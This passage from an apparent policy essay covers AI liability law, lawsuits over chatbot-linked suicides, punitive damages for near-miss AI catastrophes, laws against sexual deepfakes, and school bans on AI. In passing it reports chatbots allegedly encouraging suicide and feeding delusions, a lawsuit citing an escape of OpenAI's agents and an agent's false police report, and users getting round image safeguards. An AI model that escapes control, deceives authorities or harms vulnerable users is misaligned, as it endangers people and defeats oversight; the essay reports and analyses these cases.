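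The bill has been in the Senate Judiciary Committee since its introduction (PolicySoup, *AI LEAD Act*), and it will lapse when the present Congress ends in January. In September 2026, senators negotiated a broader draft that would have imposed a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). It would also have overridden state AI laws. Two weeks later the talks had stalled (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). In October a House Democrat floated another draft to make it easier to sue developers (Law360, *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*).

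Other legislators want a safe harbour, meaning legal protection for developers who meet a standard. Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Republican, introduced the RISE Act in June 2025. It would give a developer immunity when a professional such as a doctor or lawyer makes a mistake using its AI, if the developer has published technical documentation about the model and explained its known limits. Reckless developers would get no protection. Developers would earn immunity mainly through disclosure and would not have to show that their products met any level of safety.

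The original version of SB 813, a California bill of the same year, would have had state-licensed private bodies certify AI models and let developers use the certificate as a defence if a certified model injured someone. The bill stalled in a Senate committee in 2025.

A safe harbour gives companies certainty and a reason to adopt good standards early. But a developer that is safe from lawsuits once it meets the standard has no financial reason to do better. Standards bodies also have not settled what frontier developers should do, and if developers could choose and pay their own certifiers, certifiers would be tempted to compete by being lenient. The AI LEAD Act handles this more sensibly. A product that breaks a safety rule would automatically count as defective, while compliance would be evidence in the developer's favour without deciding the case.

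| Proposal | Effect on claims | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Liability Directive | Fault still required, but easier to prove | Withdrawn in October 2025 |
| EU Product Liability Directive | No need to prove fault; software included | Covers products placed on the market from 9 December 2026 |
| AI LEAD Act | Negligence, broken promises and strict liability for dangerous defects | In committee; lapses in January 2027 |
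| RISE Act | Immunity for some developers that publish documentation | Not enacted; lapses in January 2027 |
| California SB 813 | Certification as a defence | Stalled in committee in 2025 |

### Lawsuits over chatbots and suicide

In October 2024, Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, its two founders and Google, which had close ties to the company. Her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, had died by suicide after spending months talking to characters on the company's app, Character.AI. Her lawyers call the case the first wrongful-death suit in the United States against an AI company.

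In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida, Anne Conway, allowed most of *Garcia v. Character Technologies* to proceed. She declined at that stage to treat the chatbot's output as constitutionally protected speech, and she let Garcia use product liability law to challenge the app's design. In January 2026 the defendants agreed to settle with Garcia and with families in Colorado, New York and Texas on undisclosed terms. The settlement presumably compensated the families, but it also meant that no jury heard the evidence about what caused Sewell's death.

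Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI and Sam Altman in August 2025 over the death of their 16-year-old son, Adam. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged his suicidal thoughts and helped him plan his death. OpenAI denies responsibility, saying that Adam misused the product and that ChatGPT told him more than a hundred times to seek help.

The Superior Court of California's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026) coordinated *Raine v. OpenAI* with eleven other cases on 3 February 2026. OpenAI supported coordination and the Raines opposed it. The order put the cases on hold until a trial judge took over. That judge, Ethan Schulman, approved the plaintiffs' lead lawyers in August, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). By 1 December he had 33 cases, and no jury had decided any of them.

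In one of the newer suits, the family of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon who died in April 2026, alleges that ChatGPT neither ended the conversation nor alerted emergency services when he wrote about suicide (The San Francisco Focal, *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide*, 2026).

The plaintiffs mostly attack the chatbot's design, including a memory that stores intimate details, human-like expressions of empathy, and a tendency to agree with whatever the user feels. OpenAI replies that ChatGPT is a service, so product liability law does not apply. If Schulman agrees, the families will have to rely on other claims, such as negligence. European claimants will not face this argument under the new directive.

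Some rulings decide less than the headlines suggest. In April 2026, federal judge Richard Seeborg refused to dismiss a suit on behalf of the estate of Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother and himself after ChatGPT allegedly fed his delusions. According to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can't pull plug on family's suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*, the judge rejected OpenAI's objection to a parallel case in state court and did not decide who was to blame for the deaths.

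Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more state attorneys general followed on 14 October. According to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026), their main charge is that the company made unfounded claims about safety. This may be easier to prove than a wrongful death, because a state can focus on what OpenAI told parents and what it knew at the time.

The companies have changed their products. OpenAI introduced parental controls a month after the Raines sued, and in November 2025 Character.AI barred users under 18 from open-ended conversations with its characters. The lawsuits were probably one reason, though federal regulators and the press were also asking questions that autumn.

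### Weil's near-miss damages

Liability has limited power to deter the largest harms, because a company cannot pay more than it has and nobody would be left to sue after human extinction. Weil imagines an AI system that kills a million people. Compensation would bankrupt its developer and exhaust any plausible insurance, so the developer would have no financial reason to care whether one million people died or two million.

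In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil proposes a rule for cases where an AI system causes harm that its developer can pay for, but the same flaw could have caused a catastrophe. The court would add punitive damages for the catastrophe that did not happen. Developers who expect these damages would have a reason to reduce the larger risk.

In a hypothetical example, a model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing $10 trillion of harm, which is an expected loss of $1 billion. A firm that can pay only $100 billion bears $10 million of that expected loss, and everyone else bears the other $990 million. Suppose the same flaw also has a 1 in 100 chance of causing a survivable warning accident. To add the $990 million to the firm's expected liability, a court would have to award 100 times that amount, or $99 billion, after a warning accident, because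 there is only a 1 in 100 chance that one will happen.

The award would change the firm's decisions. Without it, a $50 million safety measure that halves both chances would save the firm only $5 million in expected payments for the catastrophe, so the firm would not buy it. With the award, the measure would save the firm about $500 million.

The example also shows the limit of the idea, because $99 billion is almost everything the firm has. If the warning accident also did more than $1 billion of ordinary damage, the firm could not pay for both. The rarer the warning accident, the larger the award has to be:

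| Chance of a warning accident | Award needed | Can the firm pay? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | $9.9 billion | Yes |
| 1 in 100 | $99 billion | Barely |
| 1 in 1,000 | $990 billion | No |

Weil concedes in a comment on his proposal that it can deter large incidents only if they are associated with smaller, more likely ones. If a model behaved well until it could do enormous damage, courts would have nothing to punish beforehand.

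A developer might also prevent the small accidents without reducing the large risk. In the example, preventing the warning accident would save the firm $990 million in expected damages without making the catastrophe any less likely. Weil acknowledges this danger and would tie the award to how far reducing the small harm also reduces the large one. That is the right principle, but a court would also have to estimate that link, and the original 1 in 10,000 chance is already hard to estimate. If the true chance were 1 in 100,000, the correct award would be $9.9 billion instead of $99 billion.

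American law would also have to change a great deal. In 2003 the Supreme Court said that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would be constitutional. If the warning accident did $100 million of damage, the punitive award under Weil's proposal would be 990 times the compensation.

By February 2026 Weil was also recommending compulsory insurance, with the required coverage rising with a model's dangerous capabilities, according to Harvard College (2026). This would make more money available to victims and give insurers a reason to inspect developers' precautions. But no insurer could cover a $10 trillion loss, and setting a premium for an unprecedented accident would take a lot of guesswork.

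Weil argues in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil, 2024) that liability should be central to governing AI. He is replying to Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung, who think it should mostly fill gaps until proper regulation arrives. He concedes that if a catastrophe might come without earlier accidents as a warning, somebody has to check the model before its release, which favours their view on the worst risks. His view is much stronger for frequent harms that companies can afford to compensate, such as those alleged in the chatbot suits.

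### Causation and innovation

Suicide rarely has a single cause, and a user may have been ill long before opening the app. OpenAI made a related argument in response to a woman's lawsuit over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University. It said it could not have known the gunman's plans and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

Chat logs resolve part of this objection. They give a court a far more detailed record than it has in most cases about a dangerous product, and disclosure rules can force a company to hand them over. But a log only shows what the chatbot wrote, not whether the person would have lived if the chatbot had answered differently. The presumptions in the European directive help claimants overcome that difficulty, but they sometimes make a company pay for a death it did not cause.

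The other common objection is that liability discourages innovation. Defenders reply that a product may not be worth selling if its profits cannot cover the harm it does. This reply is incomplete because developers do not collect all the benefits of their products. The maker of a chatbot that talks someone out of suicide earns perhaps $20 a month from that user, but may be sued for millions if the chatbot fails. A company that fears such lawsuits might stop its chatbot from discussing distress at all, which would leave some lonely people worse off.

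This is a good reason to ask whether a chatbot was worse than a reasonable alternative, instead of holding its developer liable for every death that followed a conversation. It doesn't justify immunity, which would remove the reason to look for a safer design. Small companies can get some relief without immunity. The European directive lets a manufacturer agree in advance not to recover its losses from a small software supplier, while the injured person can still claim in full.

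### Precaution after the fact

Liability combines features of precautionary regulation and crackdowns. The duty falls on the developer, but a claim for damages normally needs a victim, who still carries most of the burden of proof. The plaintiff must also blame someone. Several of the suits name Altman personally, and Garcia's named Character.AI's founders. *New lawsuits allege OpenAI negligence* (Gibson, 2026) reports that the October 2026 suits allege manslaughter and the deliberate encouragement of suicide as well as negligence. Such accusations fit a crackdown, although a civil court cannot send anyone to prison.

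A case filed in November 2026 is closer to precaution because it seeks an injunction rather than damages. In Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), four nonprofits sue Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business. They cite the escape of OpenAI's agents in July and later incidents, including a false report that an AI agent sent to the Philadelphia police. If the nonprofits win, a California judge will have to decide what the five companies must do to keep their agents under control, a decision that the state's frontier law largely leaves to them.

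## Criminal laws against AI-made sexual images

The suits over chatbots are civil, but governments have turned to criminal law against sexual deepfakes. A deepfake is a realistic image, video or recording of a person made or altered with AI. South Korea has been especially forceful. Its police caught more than 1,200 suspects in deepfake cases between January 2024 and March 2025, most of them in their teens or twenties.

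### South Korea's campaign

In August 2024, South Koreans learned of chat rooms on the messaging app Telegram where members shared sexual deepfakes of people they knew. Lists of schools with supposed victims spread online. Nobody had formally verified the lists, according to ABC News' *In South Korea, deepfake porn wrecks women's lives and deepens gender conflict*, but President Yoon Suk Yeol and other officials confirmed that such images were increasing. Police began a seven-month crackdown on 28 August and were soon investigating Telegram. Recorded cases had already risen before the discovery, from 180 in all of 2023 to 297 in the first seven months of 2024, according to OPB's *South Korea investigates Telegram over alleged sexual deepfakes* (2024).

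Korean law already punished people who made sexual deepfakes in order to distribute them. On 26 September the National Assembly removed the requirement of intent to distribute and raised the maximum sentence from five years to seven. It also made it an offence to possess, buy, save or view a sexual deepfake, punishable by up to three years in prison or a fine of up to 30 million won (about $22,000). A draft had covered only people who did so "knowingly", but legislators dropped the word after critics said it would give suspects an easy excuse. Prosecutors must still prove intent under the general criminal code.

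Reports to the police rose from 1.85 a day before the crackdown to 12.66 a day in its first four weeks, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Deepfake Sexual Crimes Reported at an Average of 12.66 Cases per Day*. By late October the average had fallen to 2.86, according to The Korea Times (2024). The sudden rise and fall probably reflects publicity more than the number of new images, because many victims would have discovered old images, or decided to report them, at about the same time.

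Police have since run two broader campaigns against online sex crimes:

| Campaign | Suspects caught | Detained | Age of suspects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deepfakes, 28 August 2024 to 31 March 2025 | 963 | 59 | 93% in their teens or twenties |
| All online sex crimes, November 2024 to October 2025 | 3,557 | 221 | About half teenagers |
| All online sex crimes, six months from 17 November 2025 | 1,506 | 87 | 47% teenagers |

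The figures for the first campaign come from 설, in *Police crack down on teen deepfake crimes*, those for the second from The Korea Herald, and those for the third from NewsTomato's *경찰, 사이버성폭력 1506명 검거…피의자 70% 이상 10·20대* (2026). The first two campaigns overlapped, so adding their totals would count some suspects twice. Deepfakes were the largest category in the second campaign, with 1,553 cases, and The Star's *Cheap AI tools fuel teen-driven rise in deepfake sex crimes* (2025) reports that teenagers made up nearly 62 per cent of the suspects in those cases.

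Sources give different South Korean police totals for deepfake sex crimes in 2024. The Korea Times gives 964 reports by 25 October, The Asia Business Daily's *4 out of 5 Suspects in 'Deepfake Sexual Crime' Are Teenagers* gives 649 cases by the end of November, and Yoon (2025), in *Deepfake, other digital sex crimes by South Korean teens nearly double*, gives 548 for the year. These totals may measure different things. The age pattern is more reliable, because teenagers make up about 80 per cent of the suspects in all three sources.

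It isn't clear whether the campaigns have reduced the problem. In June 2026 police said deepfake crimes were down on the previous year. Yet the media regulator had more than 17,000 deepfake sex videos up for review in the first eight months of 2026, according to The Korea Herald's *No. of deepfake sex videos up for review exceeds last year's figure* (2026). Both could be true, since one offender can make or collect thousands of files. Last September police arrested a Seoul police officer who had allegedly made more than 400 deepfakes of people he knew, and investigators found about 2,600 deepfakes in his possession, according to Jung's *Police officer arrested over AI-generated sexual deepfakes* (2026).

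### Diffusion, escalation and innovation

The Korean response had all three features that Cohen found at the seaside resorts. It showed diffusion by spreading from a few chat rooms to other institutions and crimes. The education ministry heard from about 800 students, the media regulator got Telegram to promise zero tolerance, and police widened their campaign from deepfakes to all online sex crimes. In the spring of 2026 they joined Singapore and other Asian countries in a month-long operation against child abuse material, in which police caught 225 people.

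The escalation is clearest in the number of suspects. Police had caught 267 between January and August 2024, or roughly 33 a month. During the first campaign they caught about 138 a month, four times as many, and legislators raised the maximum sentences. However, police detained about 6 per cent of suspects before trial in all three campaigns, so they apparently did not become more likely to detain them. This figure does not show whether courts became harsher.

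Korea's innovations were mostly legal. Legislators made it an offence to possess or view the images, and from June 2025 they let police work undercover in cases with adult victims, which had previously been allowed only for crimes against children. During the six-month campaign that began that November, police carried out 377 undercover operations that caught 181 people. Korea's legislature changed the limits on police powers openly, whereas officers in Brighton had ignored the limits on theirs. The Korean approach is easier to defend, but an undercover officer who asks for an illegal image may prompt someone to make it.

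Cohen's terms describe how a crackdown grows. A justified crackdown can grow in the same way as an unjustified one, so these features do not show that the Korean authorities overreacted. If police discover that a serious crime is more common than they thought, they ought to involve other agencies, catch more offenders and ask for powers they lack.

### American and British offences

The TAKE IT DOWN Act, which President Trump signed on 19 May 2025, makes it a federal crime to publish intimate images of an identifiable person without consent, including deepfakes. The maximum sentence is two years in prison, or three if the victim is a child. Threatening to publish such images is also a crime, but making a deepfake of an adult and keeping it private does not break this law.

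Since 19 May 2026, the act has also required platforms to remove an intimate image, and known copies of it, within 48 hours of a valid request. Victims can report a platform that fails to do so to the Federal Trade Commission, the consumer protection agency, as Hays Post's *FTC* (2026) explains. The commission can seek civil penalties of up to $53,088 per violation. Newsroom America reports that the commission sent warning letters to a dozen websites on 20 May.

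England and Wales punish more stages, from requesting an image to sharing it. Sharing an intimate deepfake without consent has been a specific offence since January 2024, with a maximum of two years in prison if the offender wanted to cause distress or obtain sexual gratification. Since February 2026 it has also been an offence to create such an image of an adult, or ask someone else to, even if nobody shares it. The maximum penalty for this newer offence is six months in prison and an unlimited fine.

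The Crime and Policing Act 2026 made it a crime to make or supply nudification tools, which turn ordinary photographs into realistic nudes. Those who make or possess tools designed to generate child sexual abuse images face up to five years in prison. Britain has also adopted a 48-hour removal rule, and Ofcom, the communications regulator, can fine companies up to 10 per cent of their worldwide revenue for failing in their duties.

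Ofcom had already used older rules to fine the operator of one nudification site £50,000 in November 2025 for not checking users' ages. The breach under those rules was letting children in, regardless of the site's purpose.

### Europe bans the product

The European Union has focused on the people who build and sell the tools. Since 2 December 2026, its AI Act has banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic sexual or intimate images of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent. According to the text quoted in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026), a provider breaks the ban if it intended the system to produce such material, or if the system's design makes this a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and the provider has not installed adequate safeguards.

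The second situation covers general chatbots and image generators. A company might comply by training its model to refuse, filtering the images it produces and correcting failures that users report. The safeguards do not have to be perfect, and Köver (2026) notes in *Wie die EU sexualisierte Deepfakes eindämmen will* that people can still get round the blocks OpenAI and Google use.

The ban also covers businesses and professionals who use a system to make such material. But the AI Act does not generally apply to people acting in a private capacity, so a teenager at home who uses AI to turn a classmate's photograph into a nude image falls under national criminal law. A separate 2024 directive requires every member state to make it a crime by June 2027 to publish such images where this is likely to cause serious harm. The regulation that introduced the ban includes a reminder that governments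 must not punish anyone twice for the same conduct.

| Law | User | Platform | Toolmaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea, 2024 offences | Up to 7 years for making or sharing, 3 for possessing or viewing | Outside these offences | Outside these offences |
| US TAKE IT DOWN Act | Up to 2 years for publishing, 3 if the victim is a child | Civil penalties for missing the 48-hour deadline | Outside the act |
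| England and Wales | Up to 2 years for sharing, 6 months for creating | Fines of up to 10% of worldwide revenue | Prison, with up to 5 years for child abuse image generators |
| EU ban | Left to national criminal law when acting privately | Subject to other EU law | Fines of up to €35 million or 7% of turnover |

The European maximum fine is the higher of the two figures for large companies, but Jarovsky points out that it is the lower for small ones, and many nudification sites are probably small. A site with a turnover of €1 million would owe at most €70,000, which its owner might treat as a business expense. An order to leave the market would matter more, but it might be hard to enforce.

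The EU's ban on AI nudifiers had little visible effect on its first day. *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today* (Mantzarlis, 2026) found that nine of the ten most popular sites were still accessible in Germany and Italy. The sites had received 6.3 million visits from the EU in October. *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (NewsIreland.EU, 2026) adds that the tenth, governed by Estonian law, appeared to be offline.

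Mantzarlis also uploaded an AI-generated picture of a person who does not exist to ten sites. None rejected it because of its content, eight began to undress it without payment, and six showed a nude result for free. Using an invented person avoided harming anyone, but because the law protects identifiable people, the test did not directly catch a site breaking it. The sites mostly asked users to tick a box confirming that they had consent, which seems unlikely to show that the person in the photograph had agreed.

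A single day is too short to judge the ban, although companies had known about the deadline since July. National authorities do most of the enforcing, and their preparations differed. Germany's network agency had received more than 40 new posts for its duties under the AI Act, while Austria had not named an authority, according to a press release from the Austrian Green party (Grüne, 2026). The European Commission asked Google, Apple and Meta how they were keeping such apps off their services, according to its *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*. The Commission's draft guidelines on the ban are open for comment until 8 January 2027.

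### From offenders to products

European politicians wanted a product ban because they thought criminal law acted too late. Grok, the chatbot on Elon Musk's social network X, had just helped users produce huge numbers of sexualized images of women and children. In January 2026, Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch member of the European Parliament, argued that investigating perpetrators afterwards could not prevent crimes on this scale (quoted in Sumsub, 2026). It was hard to blame only the users, because a large company had given them the tool.

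Existing European law also had a gap. The Digital Services Act regulates platforms and search engines, so the Commission could investigate X. But Tech Policy Press' *EU Moves to Regulate AI Nudification But Key Challenges Remain* explains that the act may not cover a standalone nudification app. Michael McNamara, a lawmaker who helped negotiate the ban, told Euronews (2026) that there was "perceived to be a lacuna in the law".

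Korean police depend heavily on companies for the data they need to make arrests. They sent 26,697 data requests to foreign platforms and messaging services and received replies to about 58 per cent, according to *As deepfake sex crimes surge, Korea's response struggles to keep pace* (Jung, 2026). A Korean regulator told a forum that overseas sites rarely remove material on request. The regulator can ask Korean internet providers to block a site, but the material stays online.

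In *Targeted and Ignored*, Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026) call for the EU to extend responsibility to app stores, payment companies, web hosts and domain name registrars. This seems sensible for sites whose owners hide offshore, because those owners still need someone to process payments and keep the site running. Mantzarlis found nudification sites relying on Google and on Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company. At least two sent photographs to a model labelled as Qwen, which Alibaba lets anyone download. The senators who investigated comics in 1954 similarly examined the supply chain.

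Companies can also push responsibility towards users. Musk said that people who used Grok to make illegal material would face consequences. Techdirt reported in July 2026 that his company xAI, which victims were suing over Grok's images, had then sued one of its own users. Police have also arrested several people for using Grok to make child abuse images, in some cases after X reported them. A user's guilt does not clear the company. If a chatbot readily undresses strangers in images, arresting one user does not stop others from using it the same way.

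The European ban therefore resembles precautionary regulation in who must act and when. Providers have to install safeguards before offering a system, and a company selling a tool for making nudes needs a reliable way to collect and demonstrate consent. But precaution usually means acting under uncertainty, and little uncertainty remained by 2026, when legislators had several years of evidence that people used the banned product to hurt others.

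### How much harm sexual deepfakes do

A fake nude can harm its victim even if everyone knows it is fake, because the people who share it still use it to humiliate her. If some of them think it is real, she also has to deny something she never did. A victim at school may have to sit in class with the person who made it.

Researchers have trouble counting victims, who may not know that an image exists. In February 2026 Unicef estimated from surveys in 11 countries that at least 1.2 million children had had their pictures turned into sexual deepfakes in the previous year. The estimate depends heavily on how well the surveyed children represent other children, and it could be too low because children can report only the images they have heard about.

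In Korea, 3,052 people aged 19 or under sought help over digital sex crimes in 2025, nearly 30 times as many as in 2018. These figures, reported in *Digital sex crimes against minors in Korea rise nearly 30-fold* (Jung, 2026), come from the national centre that supports victims and cover secretly filmed videos and other crimes as well as deepfakes. The centre began collecting data only in 2018, so some of the rise probably comes from more people knowing where to seek help.

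Shultz and colleagues searched for all 720 members of the European Parliament on 200 websites and concluded that 50 of them, including one in six of the women, were "depicted in or associated with" deepfake pornography. Eight had manipulated sexual images online. The larger figure also counts old search results for pages that may never have contained an image, and members' biographies that appeared next to links to nudification tools. These are unpleasant and may deter women from politics, but they are different from a circulating fake nude. The smaller figure is still serious, and all eight of those members were women.

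### Free expression and wrongful takedowns

Minnesota's ban on nudification technology targets a real harm, but xAI sued in July 2026 to block it, arguing that it violates the First Amendment's protection of free speech. Mike Masnick, writing in Techdirt, condemned the apps and had no sympathy for Musk, but thought the law was badly drafted, far too broad and almost certainly unconstitutional.

The European legislators tried to answer such objections by limiting their ban to realistic depictions of identifiable people. It leaves out consensual images, pictures that reveal no intimate parts, and cartoons, so a satirist can still draw a politician naked. These limits seem reasonable, although an American court applying the First Amendment might want a narrower ban.

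Anyone can download and alter an open model. AlgorithmWatch, a German organisation that studies automated decisions, warned that if developers were held responsible for every later misuse of such models, only the largest companies could afford to publish them. Köver reports that the new rules take account of this by making anyone who deliberately strips the safeguards from an open model responsible for the altered version. The original developer must still take reasonable precautions, and regulators will have to decide what those are for a model that has left its developer's control.

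England's offence of creating an image raises a different problem, because it can punish someone for a picture that nobody else has seen. Drawing or imagining a person naked is not a crime, so criminalising the making of a realistic picture needs a justification. The best one is that the maker may share the file after an argument, or someone may steal it, and the victim has no say in either. That risk justifies making creation an offence with a lower penalty than publication, as Parliament did.

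The American removal rule is more likely to affect lawful speech. A platform that wrongly keeps an image risks a penalty of $53,088, while the act protects it from liability if it removes a lawful image in good faith. If a moderator thinks there is only a 1 per cent chance that a request is valid and that the commission would penalize a refusal, the expected penalty for refusing is still about $530, and deleting the image costs almost nothing. The act provides no procedure for the person who posted the image to object.

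Digital rights groups warned that people would use false requests to remove journalism, legal pornography or political criticism. Trump gave weight to this warning in March 2025, when he told Congress that he would use the bill for himself because nobody was treated worse online. Even the Cyber Civil Rights Initiative, an American group that campaigns against image abuse, objected to the removal rule, though it supported the criminal offence.

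Supporters reply that delay is worse for victims, because an image can spread to dozens of sites in two days. Their case for fast removal is good, but it would be stronger if the act let posters appeal quickly and punished people who knowingly filed false requests. Neither change would require a platform to leave a disputed nude image online while it investigated.

### Teenage offenders

Korean children under 14 are exempt from criminal punishment. By late October 2024, police had identified 78 suspects under that age, about 15 per cent of all suspects. A family court can order supervision or education for these children and, in serious cases, send them to a juvenile institution.

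Cho Seung-no, a Seoul cybercrime investigator, told the 2026 forum that many young suspects had treated deepfakes as entertainment to share with friends and did not realise the offence was serious. This is a reason to doubt how much severe penalties can deter. A three-year sentence for viewing a deepfake is unlikely to deter a 13-year-old who does not know about it and is too young to receive it.

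Police still have reason to act when the offender is a teenager, because many of the victims are teenagers too, and a girl whose classmate has circulated a fake nude of her needs someone to stop him. Speakers at the forum wanted more education about the harm, and police have planned lessons through the officers assigned to schools. For most first offenders, an order to delete the images, stay away from the victim and attend a course would probably do more good than prison. The police figures do not show how often courts choose such measures.

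### A crackdown, but was it a panic?

Korea's response was plainly a crackdown. It was also a moral panic only if the concern behind it exceeded the harm.

Some of the alarm in 2024 probably rested on weak evidence. Besides the unverified school lists, newspapers reported a Telegram channel for making fake nudes with about 220,000 members, and many people took this as a measure of the problem in Korea. Lee Jun-seok, an opposition politician, objected that most members were probably foreign. He estimated that about 700 were Korean, based on Korea's 0.33 per cent share of Telegram users worldwide. He was right to question the larger number, but his own was no more reliable, because people who join such a channel are not a random sample of Telegram users.

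The public was also angry, and there is evidence of this beyond the new laws. The Korea Times' *387 apprehended for deepfake sex crimes this year, 80% teenagers* (2024) shows protesters rallying in Seoul on 6 September. The reaction seems to fit Goode and Ben-Yehuda's moral panic criteria of concern, hostility and agreement that the threat was serious. But public anger can be justified, and here police had hundreds of victims' reports, suspects they could name and images they could examine.

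Teenage boys resemble a folk devil in some ways, but the police treated them differently from the Mods and Rockers. Police in Brighton could make a boy leave town because of his hair or jeans, whereas Korean police normally had to connect a suspect to a particular image or chat room. Searching the phones of all teenage boys would have been much closer to Cohen's case.

The heavier penalties for making and sharing seem defensible on this evidence. The three-year maximum for viewing is harder to justify, because it covers both a man who pays for hundreds of deepfakes and a pupil who chooses to open one sent by a friend. Judges can sentence them differently. In 1964 the Hastings magistrates punished individual defendants for a whole summer of disorder, and a Korean judge would repeat their mistake by sentencing that pupil severely because deepfakes had become a national emergency.

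## Bans and penalties for suspected AI users in schools and publishing

In September 2026 the two largest school districts in the United States banned most of their students from using generative AI in school. Universities often allow some uses of it, but give zeros to students they suspect of hiding other uses. Writers have also lost work over similar suspicions. Unlike the school bans, which restrict a product, these penalties depend on identifying individual users, which universities and publishers often try to do with software that cannot prove who wrote a text.

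### New York and Los Angeles

New York City's moratorium bars schools from giving children software that lets them use generative AI during the 2026–27 school year. It applies from 2-K, a programme for two-year-olds, through eighth grade, when most students are 13 or 14. It affects nearly 600,000 children, about two-thirds of the city's enrolment, according to the NYC Mayor's Office's *Mayor Mamdani and Chancellor Samuels Put Students First* (2026). Companion chatbots, which imitate a friend or partner, are banned in every grade.

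New York City Public Schools' *A Note from Chancellor Samuels* sets out a policy that allows high school students limited use of AI. Up to 50,000 of them will join one of five pilots, including one that lets them use Quill, a reading and writing tool, for 15 minutes a week. All high school students will take two 45-minute lessons on how AI works and what can go wrong. The policy exempts assistive technology for students with disabilities. Teachers may plan lessons with AI but may not use it to grade work or to decide whether a student moves up a year.

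Mayor Zohran Mamdani argued that children need to build relationships with teachers and work through hard problems themselves. He said at a press conference that he had yet to see a study showing that AI benefits elementary or middle school students, apart from research sponsored by companies that stand to profit (NYC Mayor's Office, 2026). His position is close to strong precaution because he wants evidence that the product works before children use it.

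Los Angeles announced its own moratorium the same week. It bars an estimated 378,000 students of all ages from using generative AI on the district's laptops and tablets, as Dale reports in *LAUSD students barred from AI use*. Students aged 13 and over could previously use approved tools after a lesson on responsible behaviour online. Officials called AI an emerging technology and said they wanted to keep teaching and learning central to their decision. The district told K-12 Dive that the restrictions would apply while it reviewed classroom uses and safeguards. School board members learned of the change at a committee meeting.

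Los Angeles enforces the rule with a web filter that blocks sites and apps categorised as AI tools. The filter also works when students sign in to a district account on a personal device, but they can still open a chatbot on a phone without signing in.

Generative AI is hard to avoid, even on school computers. Klein (2026), in *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything*, quotes Victor Lee, a Stanford education professor who doubts that schools can switch it off completely, because companies have built it into search engines, design software and translation tools. Los Angeles tells students not to interact with the AI summaries in Google's search results, but students can still read them. Kelly Clancy, who leads a parents' group in New York, calls the claim that schools shouldn't try a "lazy argument". She thinks restrictions can push companies to remove the worst features from their products.

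Whether these gaps matter depends on what a ban is for. A filter can keep chatbots out of most lessons, which is what Mamdani mainly wants, but it will do little to stop a 15-year-old in Los Angeles from getting a chatbot to write an essay at home.

The bans are mostly precautionary regulation, because they restrict what schools and software suppliers may offer children. New York's published policy contains no penalty for a child who breaks it. But Los Angeles officials say their software can record students' app use "to the second" and they will share the data with parents and teachers. A school could easily start using such records to discipline students.

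In *AI and the anatomy of a moral panic* (2026), British school consultant José Picardo worries that schools are writing rules faster than researchers can produce evidence. He expects those rules to outlast the alarm, as the Comics Code did. New York has partly guarded against this by limiting its moratorium to one year and asking a panel of students, teachers, parents and experts for recommendations by April 2027. In Chicago, school board candidates have been signing a pledge to seek a three-year moratorium, according to Axios' *AI backlash comes to the classroom* (2026).

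### What researchers know about AI and learning

A Stanford review published in November 2026 shows that neither side has much evidence. In a repository of 1,686 papers about AI in education, Walker, Fesler and colleagues found only 52 that met their standard for testing cause and effect. Of the 868 papers added for the latest update, 201 used randomised trials or similar designs, but only 32 passed the screening.

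AI's effect on learning depends largely on how students use it. Those who use it to explain new material sometimes learn more, while those who have it do their work often learn less. In one study, Brazilian undergraduates with AI finished a presentation faster but did worse on a surprise test of the concepts. In another, American college students who mainly used AI to draft essays produced better ones, but the advantage disappeared when they later wrote without it. Neither kind of use had consistent effects, and no study showed whether gains last.

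The review gives Mamdani some support. Most of the studies of student use took place in colleges, and the review describes its evidence on schoolchildren as too thin for broad conclusions. It includes some studies in which AI helped school students learn, including one in which American high school students using AI outperformed classmates using a digital textbook. The evidence does not show that AI is bad for children, and it is equally compatible with a temporary ban and a careful trial.

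New York may not learn much from its year without AI, because all five pilots are in high schools. By April the panel will have heard from many people about younger children but will have no results from the city's own classrooms on whether a good AI tutor helps a 12-year-old with fractions. The panel would have learned more by trying one approved tool in a random sample of middle schools, though some parents would have objected.

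The review confirms that a university student who hands in a chatbot's essay may have missed the learning the essay was meant to produce. It did not examine detection software or penalties, so it offers no evidence that punishing students improves their learning.

### How many students universities punish

The broadest British figures, now a few years old, come from records the Guardian requested from 155 universities, 131 of which replied. Those universities confirmed nearly 7,000 cases of cheating with AI in 2023–24, or 5.1 for every 1,000 students, up from 1.6 a year earlier, according to NDTV's *Nearly 7,000 UK University Students Caught Cheating Using AI* (2025). The Guardian's *Revealed* adds that ordinary plagiarism fell from 19 to 15.2 cases per 1,000 students, so some of the new offenders had probably switched from plagiarism to AI.

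Cases of AI misuse at Northumbria University fell from 293 in 2023–24 to 171 the next year, and the university expelled nobody for misusing AI, Spark Sunderland reports. Students may have cheated less, hidden it better or faced more cautious investigators. King's College London has expelled ten students for misusing AI since 2022, according to *King's Spent £35k on Copilot AI as 10 Students Expelled* in the student newspaper Roar.

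Accusations are more common than confirmed cases. Australian Catholic University told the broadcaster ABC that it had dismissed about a quarter of its misconduct referrals in 2024, including every case where a detector's result was the only evidence (RNZ, 2025).

### The case against Orion Newby

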